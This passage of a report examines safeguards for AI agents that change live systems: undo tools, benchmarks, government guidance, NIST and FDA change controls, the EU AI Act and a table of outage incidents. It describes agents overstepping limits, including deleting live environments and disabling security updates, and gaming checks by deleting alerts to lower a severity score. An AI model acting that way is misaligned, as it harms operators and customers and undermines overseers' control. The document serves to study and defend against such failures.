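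Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still difficult, especially for data inside applications and for effects outside the service. They also acknowledge that their restrictions may miss some destructive commands. A crash could also disable the undo. At Rogers, engineers lost the network they needed for the repair, and the agent that deleted Flux removed the program that would have restored the cluster. An undo agent therefore needs a connection that survives the failure.

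The agent's notes may also need restoring, or it may plan its next attempt around changes that have been undone. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a tool that restores the agent's context and environment while keeping a memory of what the agent has tried.

### Tests with and without undo

AIOpsLab and ITBench are test suites that deliberately break a small cloud service and ask an agent to repair it. A typical fault is a wrong port number that stops one program from reaching another. Chen and colleagues compared STRATUS with other agents, all using GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

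| Agent | AIOpsLab, 13 repairs | ITBench, 18 repairs |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS with retries but no undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS with a single attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Best other agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |

On 13 AIOpsLab problems, STRATUS solved nine with undo and three without it. The version without undo took longer and cost slightly more, so extra time or spending does not explain the higher success rate with undo. But with so few problems, each one changes the success rate by almost eight percentage points.

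On ITBench, removing undo made no difference to the success rate. In eight of the 18 problems, the fault disappeared when STRATUS restarted the affected programs, so it did not have to find a real repair. Chen and colleagues note that restarting may not work against lasting faults such as wrong settings. They argue that undo would still protect a service from side effects that trigger no alert. However, STRATUS keeps any attempt that does not raise the severity, even one with such side effects.

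### Newer models and harder failures

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, tested STRATUS on 90 problems with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Several of them had helped create STRATUS. They also tested Claude Code, which used the same model but lacks STRATUS's enforced undo. In some runs they added noise, meaning brief, minor faults unrelated to the main failure:

| Successful repairs | STRATUS | Claude Code |
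|---|---|---|
| All problems, no noise | 78.5% | 75.6% |
| All problems, with noise | 61.1% | 76.3% |
| 13 problems with new kinds of failure, no noise | 59.0% | 74.4% |
| The same 13 problems, with noise | 30.8% | 76.9% |

Clark and colleagues credit undo and retry for STRATUS's 78.5%, the highest overall rate of any agent they tested without noise. The table gives this explanation only limited support, since Claude Code was close behind without noise and well ahead in the other three rows. Because the agents differ in many ways, the comparison does not show how much undo helps. A test of the same agent with and without undo, like the one on AIOpsLab, would be more informative.

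Without noise, STRATUS also repaired 61.5% of the failures it had misdiagnosed. It averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one. Being able to undo changes makes this trial and error safer, but engineers may end up with a working service and a wrong explanation of what failed.

Operators usually face several failures at once. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran services for 90 minutes and introduced about 60 faults in the first hour, with around six active at a time. They tested ten repair methods, nine of which used a language model, but did not test STRATUS. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time, though each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes and the agents got one turn every two minutes.

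Tian and colleagues also compared the errors and delays users experienced under each AI method with those when the service was left alone. With the model Kimi K2.5, five of the nine methods did worse than leaving it alone, in one case by half. With GPT-5.6 Luna, only one did worse, by less than 1%. These results support Hochstein's worry that agents can worsen an outage, but they come from tests in which Tian and colleagues deliberately set a much higher rate of faults than a typical service would have.

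Reported results from live use are much better. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, Malik (2026), who works on Microsoft's Azure network, describes agents that repair a major cloud provider's network. They resolve more than 90% of well-understood failures without human help, while unfamiliar ones still go to engineers. The system saves a device's configuration before changing it and restores it if later health checks fail. Agents lose authority over a type of incident if they fail at it too often, and if failures rise across all types, the whole system can fall back to only giving advice. This could prevent the situation Hochstein fears, in which people have to fight agents that keep making changes. Malik reports that no unnecessary repair caused harm visible to customers, but does not say how many incidents the agents handled.

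### A detector, verification and a fallback

Undo returns a system to its previous state, but that state may no longer be good enough. One of Tan's conditions for systems in which an AI decides when to replace a program is a detector for when adjusting settings no longer works. In a hypothetical case, an agent tunes the cut-off of a fraud filter every week. Criminals then learn to make payments that score the same as honest ones, so no cut-off can separate the two. The agent keeps choosing the best cut-off, and nothing alerts it that the scoring program needs replacing. A detector could track how much fraud the filter catches after each adjustment and flag the program for replacement when tuning stops helping.

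Tan considers this detector the most valuable missing piece and expects it to be harder to build than the tuning it monitors. Self-driving cars that hand control back to the driver have the same problem, because they must recognise when they are about to leave the conditions they can handle. Drivers also pay less attention as the automation improves, and then get control back at the most difficult moment. The engineers in Hochstein's scenario would be in a similar position. Tan therefore prefers an automatic fallback to a hurried handover to a person.

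Tan also requires verification before release, possibly by replaying recorded traffic, and a tested non-AI fallback. If the switch to the fallback works, the system should do no worse than the fallback alone.

This arrangement comes from Simplex, a design for control systems. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* introduces the idea with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other is slow but simple enough to prove correct. The fast program can rearrange a list's items but cannot add, delete or alter any. A checker then checks whether the list is in order, which is much easier than sorting it. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final answer is always right.

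A Simplex system rejects any control command that might take an aircraft outside its stable range, even when it is impossible to determine whether the command is correct. The Boeing 777 applies the same principle, with sophisticated software for normal flight and a backup based on the well-understood control laws of the older 747.

Simplex checks a command before it takes effect, whereas STRATUS measures the damage afterwards. Checking first is safer but requires a reliable prediction of what the command will do. Engineers can calculate the stability of an aircraft, but they can seldom predict the behavior of a large cloud service as precisely.

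The fallback also needs protection. Sha requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex program cannot corrupt the simple one, and that the simple one can act in time. Tan adds that switching between versions must be reversible and must not corrupt data. Knight Capital's return to its old code shows why compatibility matters, because the old code gave the flag on incoming orders a different meaning.

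### What undo cannot restore

A fallback can limit further damage but cannot reverse what has already happened. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. Deleted data fails the first requirement if there is no copy. A sent message fails the third once someone has read it, even if the agent then deletes it. Changing a leaked password can prevent later misuse, but it cannot take back data an intruder has already copied.

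Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each:

| Class | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a file | Act freely |
| Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| Compensable, at a known cost | Creating a database table, which leaves a trace when removed | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
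| Hard to recover | Changing access rights | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Sending a message to outsiders | Never act without approval |

STRATUS's guarantee depends on exact restoration, so it does not cover actions in the last three classes. Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 agent tools. Of the 203 tools that had any effect, they provisionally labelled 115 as irreversible. Sufi then reviewed 148 of the 536 labels with AI help and moved 67 tools to a less reversible class. People may therefore overestimate how much they can undo, though one AI-assisted review by a co-author is weak evidence.

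Restoring an old state can also destroy newer work. In one set of tests, an agent edited a file, and then somebody else changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file erased the later edit every time. A safer undo checks for newer changes first, then merges them or leaves the decision to a person.

Retrying can cause harm too. If an agent sends a payment and receives no reply, it cannot tell whether the payment went through. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how retrying without checking can create a duplicate payment. Duplicates can also happen after an undo, because the agent may word its second request slightly differently and the bank's system may treat it as new.

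An agent can leak a secret without changing anything in the system it is repairing. Waghmare and Sufi examined recorded agent runs that included 29 actions linked to successful attacks. A rule that paused the agent before each write would have caught 18 of them. A stricter rule that also paused an agent when it had read data and was about to contact an unapproved outside address would have caught all 29. The stricter rule added only nine requests for approval across 1,209 ordinary runs. STRATUS separates agents that can write from those that can only read, but this separation offers little protection against such leaks.

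### What the severity score leaves out

STRATUS reverses a repair only if the severity score rises. The loosened fraud rule described earlier would not trigger an alert, break a guarantee or make a machine unhealthy, so STRATUS would keep it.

An agent with access to the monitoring system could also lower the score by deleting an alert and leaving the fault in place. STRATUS reduces this risk by checking that the alert has cleared, the programs are healthy, and users' requests succeed before it declares a repair finished. In one test, all the programs looked healthy, but 115 of 117 trial requests failed. STRATUS kept looking and found that one service was running the wrong program file. The score could include a measure of fraud in the same way, but reports of fraud often arrive long after a repair attempt has ended.

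### Deciding whether to act

An agent can avoid some irreversible mistakes by not attempting a repair. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) proposes an agent that can also gather more evidence, call a person or deliberately do nothing.

Caution has a cost, which *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) measures for a system called GuardedAct. GuardedAct tries each repair on a simulated copy of the service, and passes it to a person if confidence in a successful rollback is below a set threshold:

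| Threshold | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Cases needing a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 12% | 94% | 5% |
| 0.55 | Below 4% | 90% | 28% |
| 0.70 | Below 4% | 82% | 50% |
| 0.90 | Below 2% | 65% | 80% |

At the highest threshold, people must intervene in four out of five cases, so the agent saves them little work. Some harm remains even then. The simulated copy also cannot reproduce everything that happens in the live service.

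## Rules on who may change what: security agencies, NIST and the FDA

GuardedAct passes a repair to a person when its confidence falls below a threshold, so whoever sets the threshold decides how much risk the agent may take. On May 1, 2026, six government security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States recommended that people make such decisions themselves. Other public bodies had already written rules for changing computer systems and medical devices, and many of those rules can also apply to agents.

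### What the six agencies recommend

The six agencies' guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, is advisory and carries no penalties. CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency among the six, announced it as a set of recommendations.

The full text, hosted by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, contains several provisions on second-order changes. It recommends that organisations prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges and run agents where they cannot write to logs. It also recommends that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval.

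The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and requiring a person to approve as well when the stakes are high. They want people to check actions where a mistake would do serious damage, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They also ask organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

One of their examples is an agent that installs security patches on a company's devices and has broad write access to the devices' files. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch everywhere and adds, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, although the insider is not in the IT group that should control it. The deleted logs might have shown what the insider had been doing.

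Several of the recommendations would have stopped this: denying the agent permission to delete logs, requiring a person to approve the deletion, and having the agent check who was asking. None of these would catch a faulty patch, because the agent has full permission to install patches and would install it on every device. The agencies' advice on testing, limited access and rollback is more relevant to that danger.

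In another of their examples, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. This second-order change improves the measurement the company gave the agent, so a reviewer who looked only at uptime would approve it.

The agencies also warn against checking permissions only once. In a third example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access for convenience and reviews it only at the start. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker later takes over a minor tool the agent uses and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made the changes. To prevent this, the agencies recommend a separate identity for each agent, short-lived credentials for important actions, and a fresh permission check on every request.

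The guidance suggests having several agents approve a moderate-stakes action, but this is a weaker safeguard if they all run on the same model. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Most companies are unlikely to accept that limit, which would exclude fraud rules, core networks and most of the other systems in the cases above.

### NIST's controls on changes

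The agencies see AI security as part of ordinary cyber security, and the best-known American cyber security rules predate today's agents. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its current revision dates from 2020. Federal agencies must apply it to their own systems, and many companies use it voluntarily.

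Its controls on changes have short codes. The last column of the table applies them to an agent that wants to move the cut-off of a fraud filter:

| Control | Requirement | For the fraud filter |
|---|---|---|
| CM-3, change control | Decide which kinds of change need control, then review, approve or reject each one and keep a record | The company lists the cut-off as a controlled setting and reviews every proposed move |
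| CM-4, impact analysis | Analyse the possible effects on security and privacy before making the change | A qualified person works out what the new value would let through |
| CM-5, access restrictions | Let only qualified and authorised people start changes | The agent can propose a value but cannot write it to the live filter |
| CM-5(4), dual authorisation | Require two qualified people to approve and carry out the change | Two people must agree, and the agent is not one of them |

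The last entry follows from NIST's wording, which refers to two individuals who have the skills to judge the change and are accountable for it. A second agent cannot be accountable in that sense. NIST also suggests rotating the approval duty among people to make collusion harder.

Software can enforce much of this. One optional addition to CM-3 blocks a change until the necessary approvals arrive and flags proposals that have waited too long. With this block in place, an agent could not skip approval just because it judged a change urgent.

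The impact analysis covers only security and privacy. An analyst could truthfully report that a higher cut-off exposes no data and opens no way into the system. The company itself would have to add the cost of missed fraud.

NIST also recommends limiting who can change live systems, partly because developers sometimes don't know which business processes depend on them. But the people who still have access may not know either. At Cloudflare in November 2025, authorised engineers changed a database's permissions without realising that another program relied on the old ones.

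Organisations do not have to adopt every control. NIST groups them into baselines, which are starting sets for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. According to myctrl.tools, an unofficial index of the catalogue, all three baselines include impact analysis and access restrictions, only the high one includes analysing changes in a separate test environment, and none includes dual authorisation. An organisation can therefore meet even the high baseline without requiring a second person to approve changes, the check that was missing when Kiro deleted a live environment.

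### What NIST has added for agents

NIST has not yet adapted these controls to AI agents. The latest release of its catalogue, from August 2025, resulted from work on deploying patches and updates safely, and NIST did not list CM-3, CM-4 or CM-5 among the changes. NIST still presented that release as current in July 2026.

A separate project is preparing what NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* calls overlays, which customise the catalogue for a particular technology. Two of the planned overlays concern agents, one for single agents and one for groups. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page updated on October 20, 2026, still described both as proposed. The only outline available there was for predictive AI, such as software that screens job applications. (The new title follows an executive order of September 29, which told federal agencies to write "super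 intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

NIST, NSA and CISA gave more specific advice in October in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though some may also suit companies that use them. The paper advises developers to give an agent only the access its task requires, to build ways to stop it quickly, and to expect that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes. A wrongly set permission could therefore cause harm even if no person misuses it.

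The three bodies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody, not even an attacker, instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. The patching agent's deletion of the logs would not qualify, because the insider asked for it, and neither would a harmful fraud rule that an engineer had requested. The definition is useful for tracking agents that exceed their orders, but a company that recorded only control incidents would miss authorised changes that went wrong.

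### Approving a series of changes in advance

NIST's controls rely on somebody reviewing each controlled change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve many future changes at once.

A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's agreement to sell a medical device, and may need it again before making a significant change. This is awkward for AI devices, which can improve every time the manufacturer retrains them on new data. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and Congress gave this approach a legal basis in 2022. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each.

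FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance. It is not binding, and manufacturers can propose another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA had defined the three parts of a plan in the 2024 version:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how it will develop, test and release them.
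- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that monitors hospital patients and warns nurses when one is getting worse. It catches 90% of real emergencies but also raises many false alarms. The FDA's scenarios include patient monitoring software, but the details and numbers here are invented.

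The company's description of modifications allows it to retrain the software once a year to reduce false alarms. The software must keep using the same measurements on the same kinds of patients. The protocol sets aside records that the company may never use for training, including 200 emergencies, 50 of them in patients over 80. A new version must catch at least 90% of all these emergencies and at least 88% of those in the older group, with fewer false alarms than before. According to the impact assessment, nurses respond better when fewer alarms are false, but retraining could make the software worse for some patients. The 88% minimum for older patients is meant to reduce that risk.

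The company then retrains the software twice:

| Version | Emergencies caught, all patients | Emergencies caught, over 80 | False alarms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 180 of 200 | 45 of 50 | 300 | In use |
| First retrained | 182 of 200 | 45 of 50 | 220 | The company may release it |
| Second retrained | 186 of 200 | 41 of 50 | 200 | The company must reject it |

The second version has the best totals but fails because it catches only 82% of emergencies in patients over 80. A reviewer who saw only the totals would choose it. With only 50 cases, part of the drop could be chance, but the company still cannot release this version because it set the limit before seeing the results. The plan also would not cover extending the monitoring to children, however well the software performed.

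Under such a plan, an agent could retrain and revise the model, while people kept authority over the range of changes and the test. A bank could do the same with its fraud filter, letting an agent move the cut-off between 880 and 920 if the new value passes a test on confirmed fraud. A move to 940 would need a person's approval. The weak point is the test, because the bank has to write it before knowing how criminals will adapt.

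Regulators elsewhere are considering similar plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for such plans. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Their output varies much more than an alarm does, so it is harder to cover with a fixed test.

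### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education. Before selling one, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3 defines the term as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

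Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. In the hospital example, the yearly retraining could qualify, but extending the software to children probably could not.

The main difference is that the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, while under the EU Act, providers of many high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. So a company may be the only one to assess its own planned changes until an authority investigates.

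The Act can also shift responsibility to a customer. Suppose a lender buys a credit-scoring system and lets an agent retrain it in a way the seller never planned. If that is a substantial modification, Article 25 treats the lender as the provider, with the provider's duties. This applies whether an agent or an employee made the change.

But the Act would not apply to many of these changes. It lists credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so the loosened fraud rule would not require a new assessment. An agent's edit to an ordinary router or database would not require one either, because the rules on substantial modification cover only changes to high-risk AI systems.

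In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act tacitly assumes a system has clear boundaries when it enters use and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. The provision for predetermined changes shows that lawmakers expected some systems to change, but it requires the provider to describe those changes beforehand, which is difficult when an agent chooses its own tools and methods. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk.

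The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Whether formal approval prevents failures

Many software engineers would object that more approval slows work without making it safer. Their best-known evidence comes from DORA, a Google research programme. In *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, Forsgren, Smith and colleagues asked nearly 1,000 people who build and run software how their organisations approved changes and how well their teams delivered software. They measured delivery by how often a team released changes, how long a change took to reach users, how often changes failed, and how quickly the team recovered.

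Respondents who needed approval from a senior manager or an outside board for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely as others to belong to the lowest-performing group. The researchers also found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

The survey cannot establish that approval caused the poor results. Respondents chose to take part and estimated their own teams' performance, all at one point in time. A company that added an approval board because of several bad outages would appear in the survey with both a board and a high failure rate. The lack of evidence for a benefit also doesn't show that there is none, especially for rare disasters, which a survey of this size would barely capture.

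Approval could plausibly do harm, though, by making teams release many changes at once. If a team makes ten changes a day and a board meets once a week, the team releases 50 changes together. When something breaks, any of the 50 could be the cause. Even if engineers can rule out half the remaining changes with each test, they may need six tests to find the faulty one, while customers wait. Rogers's staff had this problem on a smaller scale, since the company had made several changes on the night of its outage.

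DORA's researchers still favored review, preferably by a colleague while the work is in progress, backed by automated tests and monitoring. People who clearly understood how to get a change approved tended to work on better-performing teams. The survey is therefore evidence against slow approval by people far from the work, but it offers little evidence on whether a knowledgeable colleague should check an agent's edit to a core router.

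DORA's 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower delivery throughput and 7.2% lower delivery stability. The researchers suspected that, by making it easy to write more code at once, AI led to larger, riskier releases. In 2025, DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 people, 90% of whom used AI at work. More AI use was now associated with higher throughput, but still with lower stability.

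These surveys have the same limits as the 2019 survey, and they mostly cover people who use AI to write software, not agents with write access to live systems. Still, the 2025 pattern is what one would expect if teams produced changes faster than they could check them.

### How many changes a person can judge

The number of reviewers a company needs is simple to estimate:

**reviewers = changes per day × minutes per change ÷ minutes each reviewer has**

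Suppose agents propose 200 changes a day and a reviewer needs 30 minutes to judge each change. If each reviewer can spend four hours a day on the work, the company needs 25 reviewers. A single reviewer would have only 72 seconds per change.

The figure of 30 minutes is an assumption, and the right value varies widely. Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), which drew on 2,500 reviews at the network equipment company Cisco, recommended reading at most about 400 lines at a time, and no faster than about 500 lines an hour. At that pace, four hours would be enough for twenty changes of 100 lines each. Cohen's company had a commercial interest because it sold review software, but the larger problem is that length is a poor measure of difficulty. A reviewer can read a change from 900 to 940 in a second, but may then need hours to test the new value on past payments.

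Reviewers may also become less alert because bad changes are rare. If one change in 3,000 would cause an incident, a reviewer who judges eight a day will see one about every 375 working days. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people looking for an object in cluttered images missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained it, but 30% of the time when only one in a hundred did. People reviewing configuration changes probably also miss more faults when faults are rare, although these percentages don't apply to them because the task is different. A company can check for this by occasionally adding a known faulty change to the queue.

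Human approval is therefore scarce, and a company should spend it where other checks are weakest. The agencies' criteria of impact, likelihood and reversibility are a reasonable start, but the fraud example shows that the time it takes to notice harm matters too. Likelihood deserves less weight than the others, as Rogers's falling risk score showed. On that basis, a company might divide changes like this:

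| Change | Main consideration | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting one of a hundred servers | Little can break, and the effect is visible at once | Automatic test |
| Moving the fraud cut-off from 900 to 905 for 5% of payments | People approved the range in advance, and few payments are affected | Automatic test, then a count of fraud some weeks later |
| Moving the cut-off to 940 for all payments | Losses appear late, and a rollback cannot recover them | One qualified person, after a replay of past payments |
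| Deleting a route filter next to a core network | It could disable every service and the means of repair | Two qualified people, after a laboratory test |
| Changing the agent's permissions, logs or approval rules | It could weaken the checks on every later change | Two qualified people, with no write access for the agent |

If only 5% of the 200 daily changes needed human review, two reviewers could handle those ten and still have time to examine a random sample of the other 190. The sample would help show whether the company was sorting changes correctly, which Rogers's algorithm failed to do. The sorting rule belongs in the last row of the table, because an agent that could edit it could exempt its own changes from human review.

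## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Rogers sorted its changes with an algorithm that gave wrong results because it relied on earlier successes. To design a better sorting rule, a company needs to know how harmful changes got through elsewhere. The table below lists eleven incidents by date. Where the published accounts allow, the sixth column gives the time until somebody noticed the harm, then the time until somebody found the cause.

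| Incident | What changed | Who or what approved it | What a reviewer could see | Where the harm appeared | Noticed; cause found | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, August 2012 | New code and a reused flag | Nobody checked the installation | Correct new code, but not the server without it | Stock exchanges and Knight's accounts | At once; not published | Knight stopped the orders after 45 minutes |
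| Google, June 2019 | Maintenance software stopped network control programs | Automatic | Two settings that were normally harmless | Links between regions | 2 minutes; 76 minutes | Engineers rebuilt the lost configuration; about 4½ hours |
| Rogers, July 2022 | A deleted route filter | Staff, after an algorithm rated it Low | A few deleted lines | Core routers, then every service | Minutes; 14 hours | Technicians travelled to the routers; 26 hours |
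| Amazon DNS, October 2025 | An old plan replaced a newer one, then a clean-up deleted it | Automatic | A valid plan | DynamoDB, then other services | Minutes; 50 minutes | Engineers restored the record by hand; 14½ hours in all |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Database permissions, then a generated file | Engineers for the permissions, nobody for the file | The permissions, but not the query that relied on the old ones | The program that handles web requests | Minutes; over 2 hours | Engineers restored an old file; nearly 6 hours in all |
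| Cloudflare, December 2025 | A kill switch turned off a test tool | Engineers, following a written procedure | An unused tool going off | The older version of the same program | 3 minutes; under 25 minutes | Engineers reversed the change; 25 minutes |
| Amazon Kiro, December 2025 | An agent deleted a live environment | No second person | Not published | Cost Explorer in part of China | Not published | Service returned after 13 hours |
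| Cloudflare, February 2026 | A clean-up task deleted customers' prefixes | Code review and tests | Steps that worked for a customer's request | Customers' networks | 17 minutes; 50 minutes | An engineer stopped the task; about 5 hours in all |
| Cline, February 2026 | A release that also installed OpenClaw | Nobody at Cline | An unchanged program and one added instruction | Developers' computers | Not published; under 8 hours | Maintainers withdrew it; users had to remove OpenClaw |
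| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | An agent swapped a state file and ran "destroy" | The owner, in conversation | A sensible plan to remove duplicates | The live course platform | Within a day | AWS restored a hidden copy after 24 hours |
| Flux cluster, June 2026 | An agent removed a block of text | Nobody | An apparent duplicate | Nearly all live services | Within 4 minutes | The engineer reapplied the text; about 11 minutes |

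The evidence behind these rows is uneven. Official investigations cover Knight and Rogers, anonymous employees are the main source on Kiro, and most of the other accounts come from the company or person responsible. All eleven incidents were also conspicuous. A fraud filter that approves bad payments would not be in the table if nobody had noticed the losses. The table therefore can't show how often changes fail, and it probably makes people look quicker to notice harm than they are.

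Finding the cause usually took much longer than noticing the harm. Cloudflare's staff suspected an attack in November. Rogers seems to have suspected one too, since Xona Partners reports that its chief technology officer warned his counterparts at Bell and Telus of possible cyberattacks about an hour after the outage began. Cloudflare recovered fastest in December, when the failure began within a minute of the change and affected customers continuously.

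Eight of the eleven changes deleted or disabled something. The exceptions are Knight's new code, Cloudflare's oversized file and the Cline release. A removal gives a reviewer little to read, and the diff doesn't show what depended on the removed part, which matters most. The count doesn't prove that removals are riskier than additions, because nobody knows what share of all changes are removals, and deletions tend to cause the kind of outage that people write about. But it is a reason not to review a change lightly just because it only removes something.

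### How harmful changes get through review

The person who reviews a change may not run, or even know about, the system it affects. In November 2025 Cloudflare's engineers changed a database, and the program that handles web requests crashed. Cline's maintainers gave an assistant access to their own project, and an unwanted agent ended up on other people's computers. Rogers fits this pattern less well, because one company ran both groups of routers. DataTalks.Club doesn't fit it at all, because one man was responsible for everything involved.

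Changes that count as data often get less scrutiny than code. Cloudflare sent its bot file and its kill switch to the whole network at once, while new software went out in stages. Prince's list of repairs after the November outage included checking the configuration files Cloudflare generates as strictly as user input. Amazon's DNS plans, OpenClaw's instruction files and the number sequences in the subliminal learning experiments are data in the same sense. Cloudflare's February outage is the counterexample, because that fault was in program code, which colleagues had reviewed and tested.

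Some changes do no harm until something else happens. Knight broke Power Peg's counting step in 2005, but this mattered only when flagged orders reached the old code seven years later. Cloudflare's engineers merged the faulty clean-up task into their code on February 5, 2026, according to Tuber and Trumic, and it first ran on February 20. A check during those two weeks for trouble caused by the change would have correctly found none. Rogers is a poor fit here too, because its core equipment began to fail within two minutes.

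The steps taken at DataTalks.Club were defensible individually but not in sequence. It was reasonable to copy an old folder for comparison and to remove duplicates through the tool that had created them. Amazon's enactors also followed their rules at every step, and Google's outage required two ordinary settings and a bug. By contrast, the agent in the Flux case made a single wrong edit, and Kiro's deletion was a bad choice on its own.

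Past success can lower scrutiny, though only Rogers documented this happening. Cloudflare's December outage is weaker evidence. Staff had used the kill switch successfully before, but nothing in Cloudflare's account suggests that they skipped a check for that reason. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) defends such switches, arguing that systems will always behave unexpectedly at some point and operators need ways to alter them while they run.

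A check also does little good if it depends on the thing that changed. Thompson's altered compiler is the clearest example, because it produces the program that people would use to build a clean one. Among the incidents, Knight's monitoring tool lagged under the heavy trading that the fault caused, but more often the change disabled the means of repair, as at Rogers and in the Flux cluster. In a smaller failure during Amazon's October outage, a safeguard depended on the wrong signal. AWS had designed its Support Center to bypass an internal account system if that system's responses failed. The system returned invalid responses instead, and the Support Center locked out legitimate customers.

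These six patterns explain fewer of the incidents than they seem to. On the published evidence, a person reviewed the harmful change beforehand in at most five of the eleven cases: Rogers, DataTalks.Club and the three at Cloudflare. The other cases had no review, or none that anyone has described.

### What no procedure can decide

A company might hope for a program that reads any proposed change and says whether it is safe. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, rules out a perfect one. It states that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't, such as deleting a customer database. The argument for that property goes as follows:

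1. Suppose a checker could read any program and always say correctly whether it will delete the database.
2. Take any program X, confined so that it cannot reach the database. Write a new program that runs X and, once X has finished, deletes the database.
3. The new program deletes the database only if X eventually finishes.
4. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether X finishes. But Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

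The theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program. It allows one that sometimes answers "don't know", or one that rejects every program it cannot prove safe. Such a cautious checker will reject some harmless changes, and how many depends on how complicated the programs are.

The theorem also doesn't explain the incidents. Knight could have found the server it missed by comparing the files on eight machines. A fraud filter with its cut-off at 940 works exactly as written, and the uncertainty is about what criminals will do. The limit matters more for agents that write and run their own code, because a checker must then analyze programs that nobody has restricted in advance.

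### Verifying a network change

One way around the theorem is to describe changes in a language too simple to express arbitrary programs. Network engineers have done this with some success. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Network Verification*, begin with a change that a large cloud provider wanted to make to its worldwide network. Traffic from region A to region D was passing through region B, and the engineers wanted to move it to a direct route without disturbing anything else. They needed four attempts over three weeks:

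1. They edited the routers in region A, and nothing moved. Routers in region B were announcing their route with a higher preference, which region A's engineers did not know.
2. They changed the preferences. The traffic moved, but a typing error also diverted other traffic.
3. They corrected the error and then saw that the original traffic was still passing through part of region B, because of an old fault in the settings. This had been true after the second attempt as well, but they had missed it among the other differences.
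4. The fourth version worked.

The engineers already had a verification tool, but it checked one version of the network at a time. It could confirm that the network followed a lasting rule, such as never blocking a certain kind of traffic. To confirm that a change had moved only the intended traffic, the engineers would have had to write down the correct path for each of about a million classes of traffic.

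Instead, they simulated the network before and after the change and read the list of paths that differed. Such a list can have more than 10,000 entries, and an experienced engineer can check only tens of them a day. At 50 a day, 10,000 entries would take 200 working days. Engineers therefore check a sample, and a change that should have happened but didn't is especially easy to miss.

Xu and colleagues' tool, Rela, compares the two simulated networks automatically. The engineer specifies which paths should change and that all others must stay the same, so the description grows with the size of the change, not the network. The description for the example above took about ten lines, although the change moved more than 100,000 traffic flows. Rela turns the description and both networks into finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states. A program can always determine whether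 two such machines accept the same paths, because there are a finite number of state combinations to check. Rela then approves the change or lists the paths that violate the description.

Xu and colleagues tested Rela on every complex, high-risk change to one network of more than 1,000 routers over seven months. Of these changes, 93% could be described in fewer than ten terms, and Rela checked 80% of them within 20 minutes.

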